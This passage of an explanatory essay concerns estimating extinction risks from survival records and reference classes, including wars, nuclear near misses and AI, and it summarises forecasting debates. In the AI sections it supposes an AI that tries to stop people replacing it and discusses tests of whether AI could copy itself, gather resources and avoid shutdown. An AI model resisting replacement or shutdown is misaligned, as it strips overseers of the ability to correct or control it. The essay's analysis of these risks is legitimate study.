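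The anthropic shadow does return under a version of self-sampling in which you treat yourself as a random draw only from observers at the same stage of their planet's history as you, provided there are many inhabited planets. Some planets will always have survived to that stage, so finding yourself there is unsurprising however high the risk. But Crisford points out that nobody has said how to define the "same stage". It could mean the same number of years since the planet formed, since life began or since people learned to speak. Ćirković and colleagues didn't argue for such a restriction, and unless someone gives a reason for it, Thomas has the better case.

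The dispute makes little difference to estimates of natural extinction risk, because the bias stays within a factor of two unless the time needed to produce observers is nearly fixed. It matters more for the claim that a catastrophe is overdue. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow and still expects the Earth to stay habitable for millions of years, but he warns that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue and that surprisingly small human actions could trigger it. If Thomas is right, our survival gives no reason to think that any catastrophe is overdue.

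*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (Taylor, 2023) considers two equally likely possibilities, that the Cold War had a 99% chance of ending in human extinction or that it had a 10% chance. Humanity had a 1% chance of surviving in the first case and a 90% chance in the second, so its survival favours the second by 90 to 1. This lowers the probability of the first from 50% to 1.1%. Someone who believes in a full anthropic shadow would leave it at 50%.

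### Why the average toll of war misleads

Most wars and pandemics leave plenty of survivors to record them, so their frequency should be easier to estimate than that of extinction events. A long decline in their toll would be good evidence that humanity is learning to avoid catastrophes. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that the world had become more peaceful over the past two thousand years. According to the news digest *Resources*, analysts noted at about the same time that yearly battle deaths had fallen by more than 90% since the late 1940s.

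In a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo conclude that the risk of violent conflict has not been falling, and that people who track changes in the average underestimate it. The toll of war is heavy-tailed, so a few enormous wars account for much of the total. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson discovered this pattern in the early twentieth century. According to *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, he found that the frequency of wars falls as a power of their severity, with small and catastrophic wars on the same curve.

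Suppose that wars ten times as deadly are one fifth as common. A thousand years might then look like this.

| Deaths in each war | Number of wars | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 625 | 6.25 million |
| 100,000 | 125 | 12.5 million |
| 1 million | 25 | 25 million |
| 10 million | 5 | 50 million |
| 100 million | 1 | 100 million |

War kills about 194,000 people a year on average, and a single war accounts for more than half of the deaths. If wars start at random at a constant rate, 64% of 75-year periods will include none of the six largest. In such a period, the average is about 44,000 deaths a year, less than a quarter of the long-run figure. If the previous 75 years included the largest war, yearly deaths will have fallen by 97%, even though the risk of war stayed the same.

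In this example, a war that kills at least 10 million people comes once every 167 years on average, so a peace would have to last about 500 years to be good evidence of change. The chance of going that long without such a war is about 5%, a common threshold in statistics. For real wars between states, Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

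*Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* found that the intervals between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 were heavy-tailed, so some very long gaps should occur even if the causes of war don't change. For the most extreme conflicts, Taleb and Cirillo found that the time since the last one did not help predict when the next would come.

But the data are also too weak to show that the danger has stayed the same. If the rate of the six largest wars had halved, the chance of 75 years without one would rise only from 64% to 80%, a factor of 1.25. Taleb and Cirillo are right that a falling average doesn't prove a decline, but a few decades of peace are too little evidence to support or refute the claim that the risk is "not decreasing". Someone who believes that war has become less likely needs evidence about causes, such as how states now settle disputes.

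Errors in old records add to the problem. Pinker himself wrote that "we will never really know which was the worst century", in a passage quoted in *Organized violence as a never-ending story?* The estimate depends most on the few largest wars, whose deaths are the hardest to count. In the example above, halving the toll of the largest war would lower the total by 26%, while halving the tolls of the 625 smallest wars would lower it by less than 2%.

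Pandemics pose the same difficulty. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people, a fivefold range for one of the best-known pandemics in history. They also cite an estimate that diseases brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. An average over a few quiet decades leaves out events of either size.

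### Decades without nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. People cite this both as proof that deterrence works and as a run of luck that must end soon, but 81 years is too short a record to establish either. If we rule out only the risks that would give such a record less than a 1 in 10 chance, the formula for human survival allows a yearly risk of up to about 2.8% (2.3/81). At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war in the next century would be 94%. A yearly risk of 0.1% fits the record better, and at that rate the chance would be about 10%.

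The anthropic shadow would make little difference here even if it were real, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, and another model that predicts milder climate effects. They think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Taylor's post concludes that if such wars were common and people usually rebuilt afterwards, we should expect to find one in our past.

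Near misses contain more information than a count of wars. If two airlines have never had a crash, but one has had ten engine fires, most passengers would sensibly choose the other. The fires are evidence of danger, though weaker evidence than ten crashes would be. An investigator would estimate the danger by multiplying the number of fires by the chance that a fire causes a crash, which other airlines' records can provide.

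No nuclear near miss on record has ended in war, but a run of peaceful endings can rule out only the highest risks. If there have been ten near misses since 1945, and each had a 30% chance of leading to war, the chance that all ten would end peacefully was only 3%. If each had a 5% chance, which would add about 0.6% a year to the risk of war, the chance of ten peaceful endings was 60%. If each had a 1% chance, it was 90%, which is only 1.5 times as high.

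The list of near misses is also selective. Governments keep some of them secret, while writers retell the most frightening ones. The risk may also have fallen over time if leaders learned from earlier crises.

President Kennedy gave the best-known estimate for a single crisis, putting the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". This was a judgement by someone with unusual access to the facts, not a frequency. The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence against it, because peace was as likely as war even at the top of his range.

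Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use Kennedy's figure to argue that human activity is now more dangerous than nature. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, they calculate, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their bound of 1 in 14,000. But they compare one exceptionally dangerous year with an average over 200,000 years. Spread over the 81 years since 1945, the risk from that crisis averages about 1 in 240,000 a year. That is below both bounds from 200,000 years of survival, though still above the bound of 1 in 870,000 from the longer record. Human activity may well be the greater danger, since there have been other crises and there are man-made risks besides nuclear war, but the calculation for 1962 alone doesn't establish that.

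### Hazards with no past cases

For a hazard that has existed for t years without destroying us, the likelihood of a yearly rate μ is e^(−μt). If the hazard doesn't exist yet, t is zero and the likelihood is 1 for every rate. Our survival so far is then equally compatible with a negligible risk and an enormous one, so it gives no reason for reassurance or alarm.

Even once AI powerful enough to threaten humanity as a whole exists, a few safe years would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If such AI carried a 20% risk of extinction every year, humanity would still have a 33% chance of surviving the first five years.

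The record of past human survival gives some information even about natural hazards that modern life has made worse. Suppose someone claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that modern conditions would have to have raised the risk at least 14-fold, or 870-fold using their tightest bound. Someone defending the claim could try to show that air travel and crowded cities have had so large an effect. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a related warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the bounds don't account for how old threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation.

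A survival record can be evidence about the risk of a new technology if the same process already occurs in nature. Particle colliders are the clearest case, because cosmic rays have been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years. There is no comparable record for machines that can outthink people.

People can study how a hazard works even when its historical record is poor or missing. Asteroids at least 1 km wide hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which gives a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact in a given century. But astronomers have now tracked about 95% of the asteroids of that size, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. Tracking the asteroids lowered the estimate 24-fold, and finding one on course for the Earth would have raised it to near certainty. The corresponding evidence for AI is what the systems can do,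 what they try to do and whether people can stop them.

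## Disputes over which reference class AI belongs to

There is no record of machines that can outthink people, so any base rate for the danger from AI has to come from something else. People have compared AI to earlier technologies, to a more capable species arriving among less capable ones, and to major economic transitions of the past. These comparisons lead to very different answers about whether AI will wipe out humanity.

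### Three comparisons

| AI as | Cases | Record | What AI would have to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new technology | Hundreds or thousands | No human extinctions | People control it and can correct their mistakes |
| A more capable species | Many victims, one newcomer | Many extinctions | It has its own goals and competes with others |
| An economic transition | Two or three | Humanity survived and growth sped up | It changes how fast the economy grows |

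Andreessen and LeCun treat AI as a new technology. No technology has caused human extinction, but nobody has drawn up a full list of technologies, and its length would depend on choices such as whether to count the steam engine and the locomotive as one or two. The comparison also assumes that AI will remain a tool. After a boiler explodes, the survivors can build a better one, but an AI that was more than a tool might try to stop people from replacing it.

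People who worry about AI more often compare it to a new species. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 exchange between sceptics and people concerned about AI in which this comparison came up. The concerned participants pointed out that humans had driven less intelligent species to extinction, including large mammals on most continents. They thought humanity's prospects would be grim once AI was much more capable than people.

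The many cases in the species comparison all involve the same newcomer, humans, so they amount to one case if we count newcomers instead of victims. People also tend to choose examples from memory, and mammoths come to mind more easily than rats and crows, which have benefited from living near humans. Africa kept far more of its large mammals than Australia or the Americas did, perhaps because they had evolved alongside humans. One concerned participant reexamined what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared, found the record less bleak than expected, and lowered their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 22.9% to 17.5%.

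People have wiped out many species without meaning to, by hunting them for food or clearing their habitat. This weakens the objection, raised by a sceptic in the exchange, that nobody would bother to hunt down every last cockroach. A stronger objection is that people build and train AI and can test it before they rely on it, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans. The comparison therefore holds only if people fail to control what AI tries to do.

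Robin Hanson and Scott Alexander compare AI to farming and industry, and some people add the appearance of humans as a third transition. Economists picked these cases afterwards by looking for the points where growth sped up. The cases are more useful for forecasting growth than extinction. Humanity survived both farming and industry, but farmers displaced most of the world's hunter-gatherers, so the survival record depends on whose survival we count.

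### Why statistics can't choose the class

More data wouldn't settle which comparison is right, because statistics can only supply a frequency for each class an event belongs to. The philosopher Alan Hájek, a reviewer of Davidson's report, examined this general problem in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007).

Suppose 60% of smokers and 90% of marathon runners live to 80. What is the chance that a woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80? The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but neither class contains the other, and perhaps nobody has counted smokers who run marathons. If we keep narrowing the class, it eventually contains only this woman, and it has no useful frequency until we know whether she reached 80.

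Philosophers had mostly treated the reference class problem as a difficulty for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek argues that it affects everyone. Other theories of probability either require the same choice in another form or avoid it by not specifying which probabilities to hold. Someone who defines probability as personal belief, for example, can hold any consistent beliefs but still needs to know which evidence to follow.

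He proposes that probabilities are always relative to a condition. The woman's chance is 60% given that she smokes and 90% given that she runs marathons, and these statements don't contradict each other. She still has to decide which figure to use when she plans her pension. Similarly, the risk from AI could be low given only that AI is a new technology, and high given only that it is more capable than people.

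*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that the problem gets easier when someone makes many predictions at once. An insurer with a million customers can check its forecasts against deaths among smokers, runners and many other groups, and adjust them until they fit each group. But the paper accepts that statistical tools can't solve the problem for an individual case. Human extinction is such a case because it could happen only once.

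### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about reference classes on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. They wanted to know whether a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it took over the world before anyone else caught up.

Hanson started from his growth modes. In the shifts to farming and industry, useful ideas leaked out and others copied them, so no small group kept all the gains. He expected AI to speed up growth enormously too, with many organisations sharing in it.

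Yudkowsky replied that human brains had stayed much the same through both transitions, so the economic record couldn't show what would happen when the mind doing the inventing changed. He preferred to compare AI with the evolution of humans, in which a fairly small change to an ape's brain had produced a species that no other could compete with. He added that an AI that could redesign itself would be able to speed up its own progress in a way that neither evolution nor the economy could.

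Hanson objected that economists had tested their ideas about growth on real data, while Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improvement were new and untested. Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to draw one curve through events with different causes. He wanted to reason from the causes, even if that allowed only rough predictions.

Critics later called this kind of argument "reference class tennis". One side compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, for example, the other compares it to the evolution of humans, and neither has a way to show that its comparison is the right one. Yudkowsky complained in 2010 that people use the outside view to end a conversation, by announcing which class is right and refusing to discuss anything else.

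The complaint is fair when someone only names a reference class, but Hanson and Yudkowsky also gave causal reasons for their expectations. Hanson expected progress to come from many innovations that spread between teams, while Yudkowsky thought a small team with a few deep insights might be enough. So far, competing large companies with huge computing budgets have built the leading systems, which fits Hanson's account better. But the two mainly disagreed about AI that can improve itself without human help, and that question is still open.

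### What "outside view" has come to mean

Some of these arguments are confusing because people use "outside view" for several different methods. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argued that the term had spread from reference class forecasting to analogies, trend extrapolation, corrections for bias, deference to experts and a general distrust of weird ideas. He recommended naming the specific method instead of using the term.

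His main worry was that people trusted the other methods more than the evidence justified. The motorway planners' results, for example, support counting comparable projects, but they don't show that analogies are reliable or that weird ideas are usually wrong.

The methods can also give different forecasts, even though any of them could be called the outside view. Davidson's count of years without success gives human-level AI about a 3% chance of arriving in the next ten years. Deferring to the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gives a median date of 2047, and extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete suggests an earlier date.

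Kokotajlo also objected to the idea that we must rely on the outside view for AI because nobody has seen human-level AI arrive before. He thought the lack of precedent was a reason to rely on the outside view less, since past cases are most useful when there are many of them.

One reader agreed that people sometimes give reference classes too much weight, but thought it better to argue that directly than to ban a phrase. Another had found the distinction between inside and outside views very useful in practice, and didn't think misuse was reason enough to give it up. Both replies are reasonable, but neither is a reason to leave out which method one used.

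### Is any class good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that no suitable reference class exists for extinction from AI. They accept that choosing a class always takes judgement. A car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, but that is accurate enough to set a price. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is informative about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

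A good theory can make up for a missing reference class. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

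They also argue that we can't use track records to decide whose judgement to trust. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good except that the rival never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that, with a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling that the first is better.

That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get luckier. If they answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Researchers can therefore find out who exaggerates small risks in general, but a good forecaster of floods and bank failures may still be bad at forecasting AI.

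Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use these probabilities to justify burdensome restrictions, because governments owe the public reasons it can examine. They prefer policies that would help whether the risk is high or low. They don't object to forecasts of milestones, such as test scores or effects on jobs, since we can check those forecasts and learn who makes good ones.

A reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that claim needs as much evidence as the opposite one. They discuss only reasons forecasts might be too high, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. That principle is about government and doesn't lower the risk.

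Molly Hickman, who helped run the 2023 exchange, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who was right. She would use them alongside scenarios and other tools. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused the pair of misunderstanding basic Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and doesn't need a reference class.

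Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. But a government would find it hard to avoid relying on such probabilities. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster that costs $1 trillion. A minister who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance of the disaster were below 0.1%, even if no one writes the number down. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is more convincing when aimed at the precision of the published estimates.

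### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2023 exchange to find out why the participants in its earlier tournament had failed to persuade one another. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other members of the effective altruism community had recommended the experts. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

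Sceptical and concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments explained little of that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously.

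The medians don't show how much people disagreed within each group. Final forecasts ranged from one in a million to 2% among the sceptics, and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned. The most worried sceptic was much closer to the least worried member of the concerned group than to most other sceptics.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two groups, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of it. One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would close the gap by only about 5% on average. Answering several questions might have closed it further, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't know how much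 the answers would overlap.

The participants concerned about AI and the sceptics both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. They disagreed much more about the pace of later change. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

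Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and one cited earlier scares about overpopulation, Halley's Comet and the year 2000. Concerned participants started from what happens to less intelligent species. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would die out after so long, while concerned participants thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

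The starting assumption affects the arithmetic too. Many sceptics listed the steps that would lead to disaster. If there are four steps and each has a 20% chance, multiplying them gives a risk of 0.16%. Many concerned participants listed the steps needed for survival. If there are four and each has an 80% chance, humanity has a 41% chance of surviving, so the risk is 59%. Both methods can mislead people who forget that one step may make the next more likely.

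We can't tell from the study what share of the gap comes from these assumptions. The researchers inferred the assumptions' importance from what participants wrote and from how little of the gap the other explanations accounted for. They also chose participants who already disagreed strongly, so the exchange doesn't show how common such assumptions are.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the concerned group had to rely on long theoretical arguments, because sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain it. Another commenter appealed to a reference class of arguments, replying that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when the people making them have no alternative.

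### Working with several classes

People who disagree about the right class can make their disagreement easier to examine by defining the class, the outcome and the period before they count anything. "Species that humans wiped out" has an extinction rate of 100% by definition, while "large mammals living on a continent when humans arrived" allows for survivors. Many of those mammals died out over thousands of years, so their record doesn't show what AI might do by 2100.

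Forecasters who disagree about the reference class can calculate an estimate from each class and show the whole range. Suppose they agree on a list of 1,000 important technologies, none of which caused human extinction; two economic transitions, both of which humanity survived; and 100 species of large mammal, 60 of which died out. Laplace's rule adds one to the number of extinctions and two to the number of cases, then divides the first total by the second.

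| Class | Extinctions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 0 of 1,000 | 1/1,002, or 0.1% |
| Economic transitions | 0 of 2 | 1/4, or 25% |
| Large mammals | 60 of 100 | 61/102, or 60% |

The 25% mainly reflects the rule's starting point of 50%, which two cases without an extinction only halve. It is not a compromise between the other two figures, although it looks like one. We can therefore set the economic transitions aside for this question.

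A simple average of the other two estimates would be about 30%, but it would treat both comparisons as equally apt. It makes more sense to weight each class by the chance that AI will share the feature that matters. Let w be the chance that AI comes to have goals that conflict with ours and that people can't control it. The risk is then

w × 60% + (1 − w) × 0.1%.

The risk is 0.7% if w is 1%, 6% if w is 10%, and 20%, the concerned group's median, if w is a third. The sceptics' 0.12% requires a w of about one in 3,000, and few sceptics would claim to be that sure. Most would probably dispute the 60% instead, because they expected AI to need centuries to gain so much power. The technologies hardly affect the result, and the disagreement is about whether people can control AI and how long they have to learn.

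The last remedy is to test each comparison on questions that we can already answer or will soon be able to. Some questions don't help, such as whether AI can solve new problems in mathematics. It now has, but the median sceptic's forecasts in 2023 implied that such a result wouldn't change their estimate of the risk.

The question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown is a better test, because an ordinary tool wouldn't do these things. The median sceptic gave a yes by the end of 2030 a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. A yes would therefore favour the concerned group by 25 to 1, while a no would favour the sceptics by only 99 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1. Participants would still draw different conclusions about the danger from a yes. One concerned participant would have lowered their forecast from 60% to 3%, reasoning that only an AI with good intentions would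 let people see what it could do.
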